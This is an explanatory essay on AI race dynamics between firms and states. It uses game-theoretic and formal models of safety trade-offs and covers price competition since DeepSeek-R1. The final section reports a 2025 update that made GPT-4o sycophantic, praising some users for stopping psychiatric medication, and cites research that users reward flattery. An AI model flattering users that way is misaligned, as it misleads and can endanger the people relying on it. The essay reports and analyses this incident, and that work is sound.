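# Whether competition among AI firms and states can produce coordinated, beneficial AI development

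## What coordinated, beneficial development would require

A small number of companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The leading American ones are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google and xAI. They compete for customers, capital and staff, while the governments of the United States and China compete for the power AI may bring. The heads of these companies warn that AI could do great harm if developers build it carelessly or too quickly. Their ability to act on that warning depends on whether parties that gain by being first can agree to limits that require each of them to give something up.

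### The parties and their interests

An AI company with a lead attracts customers, whose money pays for training its next model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, more than OpenAI for the first time. But within days, Axios's *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called the lead possibly "fleeting" and pointed to Google's plan to raise $80 billion for its own AI build-out. So each company fears falling behind a rival if it holds back, even though it also fears a disaster.

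Investors gain from fast growth and from stock market listings at very high prices, and they lose if growth slows. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official at the Council on Foreign Relations, noted in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI stocks fell during the week in September 2026 when the heads of the leading companies called for slower development. Martin also cited a projection that AI capital spending could reach 2.5 percent of US output in 2027. Much of that money goes to chipmakers, whose sales rise as AI companies try to outbuild one another. A slowdown threatens their orders, and export controls bar them from selling advanced chips to certain countries.

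Governments also want growth, but security matters more to them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to become the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. This is a forecast, and his company would supply one side in such a conflict, but a government that finds the comparison even half plausible has a reason to hurry. Washington fears that China will catch up, while Beijing fears permanent inferiority and has grounds to, given proposals like Amodei's to deny China chips.

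AI companies and states compete in overlapping races. In the simulation exercises behind *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), companies raced each other, sometimes with state backing, and states also raced each other directly. An agreement that eases one of these races may not stop the others.

### What the optimists promise

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei imagined the five to ten years after AI becomes smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies. He expected most diseases to be defeated, and guessed that perhaps half of the AI-driven health gains could reach even the poorest countries in that time. His "dream scenario" for developing economies was 20 percent annual growth, which he said would not happen by default.

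Amodei treats the technology itself as close to inevitable because market forces drive it. The coordination he proposes is among states. A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and build military superiority. It would then offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported its strategy, and outsiders would eventually join because joining would benefit them more than competing. This plan gives countries a real incentive to coordinate, but it is also a plan for winning a race. The coalition has to be well ahead before its offer is worth accepting, and in the meantime the countries it means to isolate have every reason to speed up their own AI development.

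Amodei offers nothing as definite for rival companies. The essay presents them as partners of democratic governments, and part of his hope rests on a belief that ordinary intuitions about fairness and cooperation tend to bring people onto the same side over time. In January 2026, his *The Adolescence of Technology* described the earlier essay as the dream of a civilization that had already dealt with the risks. By June he wanted governments to require outside testing of frontier models and block unsafe ones, much as aviation regulators do with aircraft, which makes the state the coordinator. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argued that the size of the risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. That is reassuring to the extent that those people are free to choose, but competition limits their options.

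In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a shorter route. Developers would first solve the alignment problem, by guaranteeing that AI systems act toward what people collectively want over the long term. They would then make superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country." Users would have a lot of freedom within broad bounds set by society. The plan's safety depends on the order of these steps, but Altman does not explain what would keep a company from selling superintelligence before alignment was solved. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman was reassuring readers about a future that by default goes badly.

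### Three tests

Both men treat three outcomes as one, though one can happen without the others. The first is that incentives lead companies to build technology that people find useful and can afford. The second is that incentives lead companies to spend as much on testing, security and restraint as the public would want, since the public would bear much of the harm. The third is that the gains reach people beyond the companies, their investors and their home countries.

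Success on one criterion is weak evidence of success on the others. Amodei points out that markets spread mobile phones through sub-Saharan Africa without any need for philanthropy. If AI models spread the same way, that will show that they are useful and, to some extent, shared, but not whether they are safe. Sharing also has two parts, since access to a cheap product is different from a share of the income it generates. Amodei worries about an economy stuck in "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality," in which medicines improve but wages disappear.

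Coordination means common limits or standards. For example, all frontier developers might run the same tests before a release, or hold back a certain class of model until safeguards exist. This doesn't require a joint laboratory. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then researchers at OpenAI, stress in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies can stop competing over who spends least on safety and still compete in research.

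### Why a market may supply too little safety

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who acts. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles with a possible brake fault. Drivers will pay for good brakes to protect themselves, which gives the manufacturer a reason to fit them. Pedestrians are also at risk from faulty brakes but have no part in the sale, so their safety affects the manufacturer's profits only through courts, regulators or public anger.

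AI can harm many people who are not its customers. A biased program for assessing criminal defendants harms the defendants, but the customer is a court. Workers displaced by automation are often not the people who profit from it. A large enough disaster could cost more than any company or insurer can pay, so the public would bear part of the cost even under a strict liability law. Customers also can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, which weakens the market reward for safety.

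Competing AI companies have a reason to agree to slow down only when rushing hurts them too, whether through lost trust in the whole industry, punitive regulation or a catastrophe that harms everyone. If the harm were purely an externality, falling only on outsiders, two companies could both be content to rush, and talks between them would not help the public.

When safety work puts companies at a disadvantage, competition can become a race to the bottom, in which each party cuts safety because it expects its rivals to do so. If one company trims its testing to release sooner, the others expect to fall behind and trim theirs too. The final ranking is roughly what it would have been anyway, but every product is more dangerous. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues argue that they don't behave like this because regulation, liability and consumer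 demand have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. They also acknowledge that the race depends on a real advantage in being first, which is far from universal, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and often do better.

Competition that hurts every company in a market can still benefit other people. In a price war, the sellers all lose and their customers gain, and antitrust law exists partly to stop sellers from agreeing to end it. An agreement among AI companies should therefore be judged by what it limits.

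A race to the top is competition in which one party's better practice pushes its rivals to match it. Anthropic says this is its strategy. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei defended it in October 2026 by saying that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months and had turned away firms under Chinese control. Even if such restraint is costly and sincere, it starts a race to the top only if customers, staff or regulators reward it and rivals want the same reward.

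### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models of this situation. Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to develop an AI model carefully, with full testing, or fast. In the tables below, each cell lists A's payoff first. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two arrested robbers. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet they would both be better off if they kept silent than if they both confessed.

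| Prisoner's dilemma | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by being fast. A therefore does better by being fast whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both choose speed and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. This result depends only on the order of the payoffs. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the temptation to defect alone (4) exceeds the reward for mutual cooperation (3), which exceeds the punishment for mutual defection (2), which exceeds the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (1).

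Enforcement helps here where promises don't, because a company that fully believes its rival's promise to be careful still gains by breaking its own. Suppose a regulator takes 2 points from any company that goes fast. Going fast then earns 2 points against a careful rival and 0 against a fast one, while being careful still earns 3 and 1, so both companies choose care. With these payoffs, any certain penalty above 1 point is enough. If inspectors catch only half of the violations, the penalty has to exceed 2 points, so verification (checking from outside whether a party keeps to an agreement) matters as much as the size of the penalty. A bonus of more than 1 point for care would work equally well, and a race to the top would have to provide one.

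The stag hunt comes from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. The payoffs here come from Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* (2001), with care replacing the deer and speed replacing the hare.

| Stag hunt | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A is fast** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose between care and speed. If only A is careful, it pays for the testing, loses the market and still faces the danger, so it gets 0. If B is careful too, A gets 4 from care but only 3 from speed. Once both expect care, neither gains by switching to speed, so they don't need the threat of punishment to stay careful. But mutual haste is just as stable. Speed yields 3 whatever B does, while the expected value of care is 4 times the probability that B is careful,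 so A does better with care only if that probability is above 75 percent.

Coordination gets harder with more parties. Hume wrote that two neighbors may agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. The problem can arise with only four companies if any one of them can spoil the result for the rest. If each company thinks every rival is 90 percent likely to be careful, independently of the others, it sees about a 73 percent chance that all three rivals will be careful. If that chance is too low to justify being careful itself, all four go fast.

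The stag hunt requires assurance, meaning good evidence about what the others are doing. Published test results or outside inspectors could supply it. Statements of intent are weaker evidence, at least if a fast company does slightly better when its rival is careful, as a hare hunter does when fewer others hunt hares. Each company then wants its rival to be careful regardless of its own plans, and will say whatever encourages that.

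Repetition can turn the first game into the second. Skyrms works through a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above and a 60 percent chance, after each round, of another. A player who cooperates until the other defects, then always defects, earns 7.5 in total against a player with the same policy. A constant defector earns only 7 against that policy, so cooperation becomes the best reply to cooperation. Two constant defectors get 5 each, and that outcome is also stable. If the chance of another round falls below one half, cooperation is no longer the best reply. AI companies do compete repeatedly, with each release. But a company may come to believe it is playing the last round because one breakthrough will settle the contest, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that builds more capable AI systems.

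Martin wrote that the AI companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, with none willing to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. That sounds more like a stag hunt. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, the assurance wouldn't help, because a company certain that its rival would hold back would speed up. Public statements can't settle which game the companies are in, because a company in either game would like its rivals to slow down. Much depends on how badly the companies expect a disaster to hurt them. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They find that only racing is stable when the risk of a shared disaster is low, both racing and mutual restraint are stable when it is intermediate, and only restraint is stable when it is high.

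## A formal model of a race, and when rivals cooperate

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt leave out how far ahead one company is, which largely determines how cautious it can be without falling behind. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a short mathematical model around the size of the lead. They assume that the first true AI will be extremely powerful. Several teams race to build it, and a team can get ahead by skimping on safety.

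### How a lead pays for safety

Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The enmity e is how much worse a rival's safe win is for a team than its own. A team doesn't care which team wins safely if e = 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

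Suppose all capabilities are public and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up. Full safety reduces a team's capability by one unit, so this lead offsets three tenths of that reduction. Let e be 0.5, and suppose the leader tries a safety level of 0.8. If the runner-up accepts defeat, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. If it cuts its own safety to just below 0.5 (the leader's 0.8 minus the lead of 0.3), it wins the race and its expected payoff is almost 0.5. The runner-up therefore does better by undercutting, so the leader can't stay at 0.8.

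More generally, the runner-up can win with a safety level just under s − lead, which is also its expected payoff from winning. Accepting defeat gives it s(1 − e). Undercutting pays if s − lead is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > lead/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that doesn't provoke this:

s = min(1, lead/e)

It has no reason to go lower, because it would win anyway and only add to its own risk. With a lead of 0.3, the results are:

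| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

The technology and the lead are the same in all three rows, which differ only in how much the rivals mind losing to each other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing this enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. The model is useful for showing which changes raise or lower the risk, but its percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure a real company's lead relative to how far full safety would set it back.

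### More teams, and more information

The leading team needs a gap between itself and the second-best team, and extra competitors tend to narrow that gap. The model assigns each team a random capability between 0 and some maximum, with every value equally likely. If the maximum is 1, the average gap between the top two teams is 1/(n + 1) for n teams, or 0.33 for two teams, 0.25 for three and 0.17 for five. At full enmity, the average risk of disaster is then 67 percent with two teams, 75 percent with three and 83 percent with five.

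A higher maximum capability makes skill matter more relative to corner-cutting, which lowers the risk. When capability hardly matters, teams can compete only by taking risks, and they end up taking no precautions.

The paper's most surprising finding is about secrecy. Its formulas give these disaster risks for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
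|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximum capability 2, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Maximum capability 0.5, enmity 0.5** | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Total ignorance is always safest, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has less reason to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this state, since people knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Companies that can test one another's released models are closer to the case in the right-hand column.

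Whether private or public information is more dangerous depends on how much capability matters and how much enmity there is between teams. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever one rival is close behind. As the maximum capability rises, the chance of a close rival falls, but the chance that every team is weak falls much faster, so public information ends up more dangerous than private. But if capability matters little and enmity is low, public information is safer.

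In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to the race, which made secrecy look worse. The highest score always wins in the 2013 model, but in theirs it only improves the odds, by an amount that depends on how "decisive" the race is. At a decisiveness of 6, a net advantage of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning. If decisiveness rises without limit, their equations reproduce the lead/e rule. If it falls, states gain less by cutting corners and become more careful. In a case they plot with high enmity, public information is more dangerous than private information when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer when it is lower.

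Their historical examples include the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The case shows how secrecy can make a country race against a lead that doesn't exist, but it doesn't test the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose it as an illustration.

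Secrecy does more harm when rivals are trying to restrain each other, a possibility that the 2013 model leaves out. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that develop models internally and reveal them only after a delay. When the risk of disaster is intermediate, mutual restraint can last only if the delay is short. A long delay lets a firm that breaks the arrangement build a large lead before its rival can respond. So even if publishing every company's capabilities would intensify a race, companies that have agreed to slow down need some way to see whether the others are slowing down too.

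### Does the winner take all?

In the 2013 model, the race has one finish line and one prize. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may instead be a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead but none wins permanently. Companies would still have a reason to hurry, especially if they were close together, but one that came second could try again.

States have more reason than companies to believe in a final prize. The usual argument is that the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most intellectual work as well as people can, would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that this isn't obvious, and that a state worried about an adversary gaining such an advantage has as much reason to cooperate as to race. The second point depends on the cooperation being enforceable, because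 a state that expects its adversary to cheat won't feel safer for having signed an agreement.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) raise a more basic objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that AI will transform society, but argue that human and organizational change will set the pace more than the models' capabilities. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so the next question is how to make testing faster. They accuse many AI chief executives of technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will simply overcome such obstacles. They find the same belief among some of the industry's harshest critics, who concentrate on slowing the models' development. Narayanan and Kapoor had already set out this general outlook in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where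 "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet.

The essay by Kapoor and colleagues bears on how much a company or state would gain by winning a race, though it doesn't model one. If hospitals need five years to use a new capability, a company that reaches it six months early gains little in that market, and its rivals have time to catch up. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make it hard for anyone to keep the gains to itself. On this view, companies and states have less reason to race than they think.

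I find this more convincing for medicine than for cyberattacks or weapons, where a user may not need anyone's permission.

Recursive self-improvement would also take place inside a company, away from slow institutions. Kapoor and colleagues take that prospect seriously, but in their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents wrote. The team sees AI improving rapidly at tasks with easily checked answers, and a growing gap between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended work.

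This dispute matters because the prize may be the main reason companies rush. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modeled three companies moving from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. When the companies race, they take 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the risk is about 4 percent. Each company races partly to beat the others and partly because it bears only a share of the danger it adds. By Gan's averaged measure, the contest for the prize explains 65 percent of the difference in risk, or 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the results illustrate a mechanism and don't estimate real danger.

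Sharing the prize would weaken this motive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the race is no longer winner-takes-all if rivals promise to share enough of the winnings. In Gan's model, companies would also slow to the coordinated pace if they published every research finding immediately, since none could get ahead. Real companies publish late and selectively, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

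### Does safety always cost speed?

Every precaution in the 2013 model makes a team slower. In practice, some safety work also makes a product better, and customers may pay for that. Askell and colleagues assume only that money spent on safety adds less to speed than the same money spent elsewhere. They still expect some precautions to be pure cost, such as delaying a release or abandoning a profitable but dangerous product.

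Making safety easier to achieve doesn't guarantee a safer race, though. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. Making a dangerous version somewhat safer can persuade a state to deploy it instead of a milder one, which can raise the total risk. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce that risk.

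They also found an exception to the rule that a bigger lead is safer. A state that is far behind gives up, but one only moderately behind may gamble if it is capable and hates losing. In that case, the risk falls when it catches up. The 2013 model can't produce this result because its leader always wins and the runner-up never deploys anything.

Regulation is therefore more useful in some races than in others. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, distinguish the conditions under which safe behavior is best for the group from those under which it spreads by itself because it benefits those who adopt it. A rule is most useful when safe behavior is best for the group but wouldn't spread by itself, and it adds little when safe behavior would spread anyway.

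### Who suffers in a disaster

A disaster in the 2013 model is equally bad for every team. The model gives it a payoff of 0, but its severity still matters, because enmity (e) is what a team loses if a rival wins divided by what it loses in a disaster. Suppose that winning is worth 1, a rival's safe win 0 and a disaster −1. A team then loses 1 if a rival wins safely and 2 in a disaster, so e is 0.5. With a lead of 0.3, the risk is 40 percent, compared with 70 percent if the two outcomes were equally bad. Bitter rivals can therefore behave carefully if they fear a disaster much more than losing to each other.

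Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply this idea to two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and find four possible situations:

- If the feared cost is high enough, both states pause out of self-interest.
- If it is low compared with the fear of losing, both race, especially when they are nearly level.
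- In between, there is a stag hunt, in which each will pause if it trusts the other to.
- Sometimes the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

A mutual pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but the answer they favor isn't built into the model. The model doesn't establish how much governments actually fear a catastrophe.

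*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the gloomier conclusion that if all players bear the cost of a catastrophe equally, that cost cancels out of the decision to race. The two results are compatible because how much the danger matters to a player's decision depends on whether holding back could prevent the disaster. A company that expects its rival to rush regardless may face much the same disaster either way, so the danger gives it little reason to hold back.

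Equal harm is also a strong assumption, since people outside the race may suffer most. Companies may disagree about how likely harm is, and then the least worried one determines how fast the others move.

People may weigh danger less carefully than the agents in these models do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 participants play a race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5, but unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players were no more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, and their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. They were more likely to play unsafe if their opponent had just done so, and they tended to take more risks when they were behind. The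 researchers found these last two patterns in exploratory analysis, after their planned tests had found nothing, and a player's setback didn't hurt the opponent. The experiment is still a reason to doubt that warnings about danger will slow a company that is behind.

### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues identified five conditions that would make AI companies more likely to cooperate, meaning that each keeps up an acceptable level of safety work. The stag hunt payoffs used earlier show how these conditions work. With those payoffs, a company needs to be more than 75 percent confident that its rival will take care before care is the better choice. Changing any one payoff by 2 points in favor of care lowers that threshold to 50 percent.

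| Condition | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Confidence that the rival will be careful | Inspectors confirm that the rival ran the tests it promised |
| Shared upside | Payoff when both are careful rises from 4 to 6 | Hospitals start buying AI once all the major developers pass the same tests |
| Low exposure to a rival's defection | Payoff from being careful alone rises from 0 to 2 | Long contracts keep customers with a careful company while its rival releases first |
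| Low advantage from defecting | Payoff from being fast alone falls from 3 to 1 | Customers pay less for a model that skipped the tests its rival ran |
| Shared downside | Payoff when both are fast falls from 3 to 1 | A rush by the whole industry leads to harsh regulation of every company |

One measure can help meet several conditions. A 2-point fine on any company that goes fast reduces both the advantage of defecting and the payoff from a mutual rush, and the necessary confidence falls to 25 percent. A disaster that takes 2 points from every company whenever anyone rushes lowers the necessary confidence only to 50 percent, because it also hurts a company that was careful alone.

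Trust and incentives also affect each other. If a company sees that its rival has more to gain from being careful, it has more reason to trust that rival, and each company's visible trust can encourage the other's. Distrust spreads the same way. Close competition makes trust harder because cutting a few corners can then change who is ahead.

A company that adopts the coordinated pace alone may not achieve much, because in Gan's calibration its rivals slow down only part of the way. A company that wants to reciprocate also has to know whether its rivals are cooperating. Askell and colleagues warn that there may be no clear line between keeping and breaking an agreement to develop AI responsibly, and that a company may fall short without meaning to. Rivals can check a promise to run a particular test before release more easily than a promise to be careful.

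## Price competition since DeepSeek-R1: what markets deliver and what they neglect

Models of a race include the danger that rivals create for each other but leave out their customers, who may gain a lot from the rivalry. AI companies have competed hard on price since January 2025, and the strongest case for competition rests on the results.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the rivals it woke

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. It did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on math and coding tests. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text no longer than a short word. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. The research institute Epoch AI, in *Open-weight models*, puts R1's cost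 at a thirtieth of o1's.

On January 27, shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17 percent. The loss of nearly $600 billion in market value was the largest any company had suffered in a day. Investors feared that if a firm under US chip restrictions could build such a model cheaply, the whole industry would need fewer chips. They soon changed their minds, and by July Nvidia was worth more than $4 trillion.

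Altman called the new competitor "invigorating" and promised to "pull up some releases." Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini at $4.40 per million output tokens and let free users try it. OpenAI had announced in December that o3-mini would arrive around the end of January, so R1 doesn't fully explain the release, but the offer to free users came after R1. Customers gained from this response, though in the race models a smaller lead also makes developers less cautious.

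R1 mattered more as a threat than as a product. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody did economically valuable work with it. The paper says that two Chinese open-weight models from 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of Luna, the cheapest version of GPT-5.6, by 80 percent, three weeks after the model's launch. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) names cheap Chinese models as one source of pressure. In August, according to Huxiu's *Kimi涨价、OpenAI降价* (2026), Google priced a new model at half the rate of its predecessor and Anthropic dropped a planned 50 percent increase.

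OpenAI attributes its 80 percent price cut to efficiency. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI models, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 reduced serving costs by 20 percent by rewriting the low-level code that runs it. That saving alone can't cover the price cut, so OpenAI either found other savings or accepted a thinner margin. Some of the low prices may not last. Huxiu also reports that Moonshot AI charges more than 3.5 times as much for Kimi K3's output as for its predecessor's, and that DeepSeek has announced a large price increase.

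### How far behind the open models are

Estimates put the best Chinese or open-weight models about four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), have measured the gap.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general capability, April 2026 | About 8 months |
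| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general capability, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, general capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek picked for its own report, V4 Pro looked only two months behind. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. The private tests are probably the better guide. Even so, an American company that delayed a release by eight months for safety work could expect an open-weight equivalent to be available already.

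### What a fixed level of capability costs

In November 2022, GPT-3.5 scored 64.8 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Price data from Epoch AI show what a customer later had to pay for a model at least that good:

| Date | Model | Developer | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | $20.00 |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI | $2.00 |
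| November 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, updated | OpenAI | $0.75 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Google | $0.13 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | $0.10 |
| October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | Google | $0.07 |

The price fell about 286-fold in 23 months, or roughly 19-fold a year, and four companies in turn held the lowest price. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that Stanford's AI Index for 2025 gives the same endpoints. Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year across six benchmarks.

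Prices per token exaggerate the fall in costs, because newer models often write far more tokens to answer the same question. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the cost of running a whole benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. The paper also tries to separate the causes by comparing open-weight and closed models. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it, and a faster price decline among closed models suggests that profit margins are shrinking. By this estimate, competition explains less of the fall than better algorithms, which account for a factor of about three a year. The comparison doesn't show whether companies improved their algorithms because they had rivals.

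Over the same period, the cost of running the newest and best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they are bigger and reason at greater length. But competition has made last year's capability very cheap. In July 2026, Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* compared Luna with GPT-5.4, OpenAI's flagship in March, which had the same test score at about 13 times the price. In July, OpenAI was charging 50 times Luna's price for the fastest version of its top model.

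### What users gain beyond what they pay

Economists call this gain consumer surplus. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. They estimated that the average user would want $124.50. Across 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Consumers worldwide paid the companies about $14 billion in 2025. A newer survey on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* page raises the total to $183 billion for July 2026. The latest increase came from new users, as the value per user fell slightly after March.

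Users' valuations varied widely around the average. Half of the users would have given up chatbots for about $11, and if everyone valued them at that level, the total would be only $16 billion. The offers were also hypothetical, and the estimate leaves out harms such as lost skills or compulsive use. Even if the true figure were half of $172 billion, though, users would still be gaining six times what they pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Such close substitutes are hard to sell at a high markup.

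### Many suppliers and the concentration of power

Competition may protect people from AI companies. A supplier with several close rivals can't easily overcharge customers or dictate what they may do, because customers can switch. Willison, for example, moved a demonstration site from a Google model to Luna on the day of the price cut. A downloaded model offers stronger protection, because its developer can't take it back. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that open models keep power out of the hands of a few companies.

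This protection depends on companies continuing to give away models that are expensive to build. Meta had an interest in undercutting its closed rivals, but in July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that it would have to be careful about what it released openly. The most capable open-weight models of 2026 came from Chinese companies, which are all subject to the same government. Open models that lag by several months also offer little protection if recursive self-improvement lets the leader get far ahead in that time. The argument is strong for a more ordinary monopoly, with high prices and arbitrary terms.

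### Competition for user approval

Customers can easily compare prices, but they may like a product that is bad for them. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was absurdly flattering. Some users posted conversations in which it praised them for stopping their psychiatric medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained the cause of the flattery in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). In training, a model learns to produce answers that score well on a mixture of signals. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, users in a small trial liked the new version, and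 OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it released the model. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release.

A monopolist could have made the same mistake, but users' approval matters more when they can leave in minutes, and they do seem to reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports that people who got flattering answers when discussing a personal conflict with a model became less willing to repair the relationship, yet rated the answers more highly and were more inclined to use the model again. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that it quickly restored the old model for paying subscribers.

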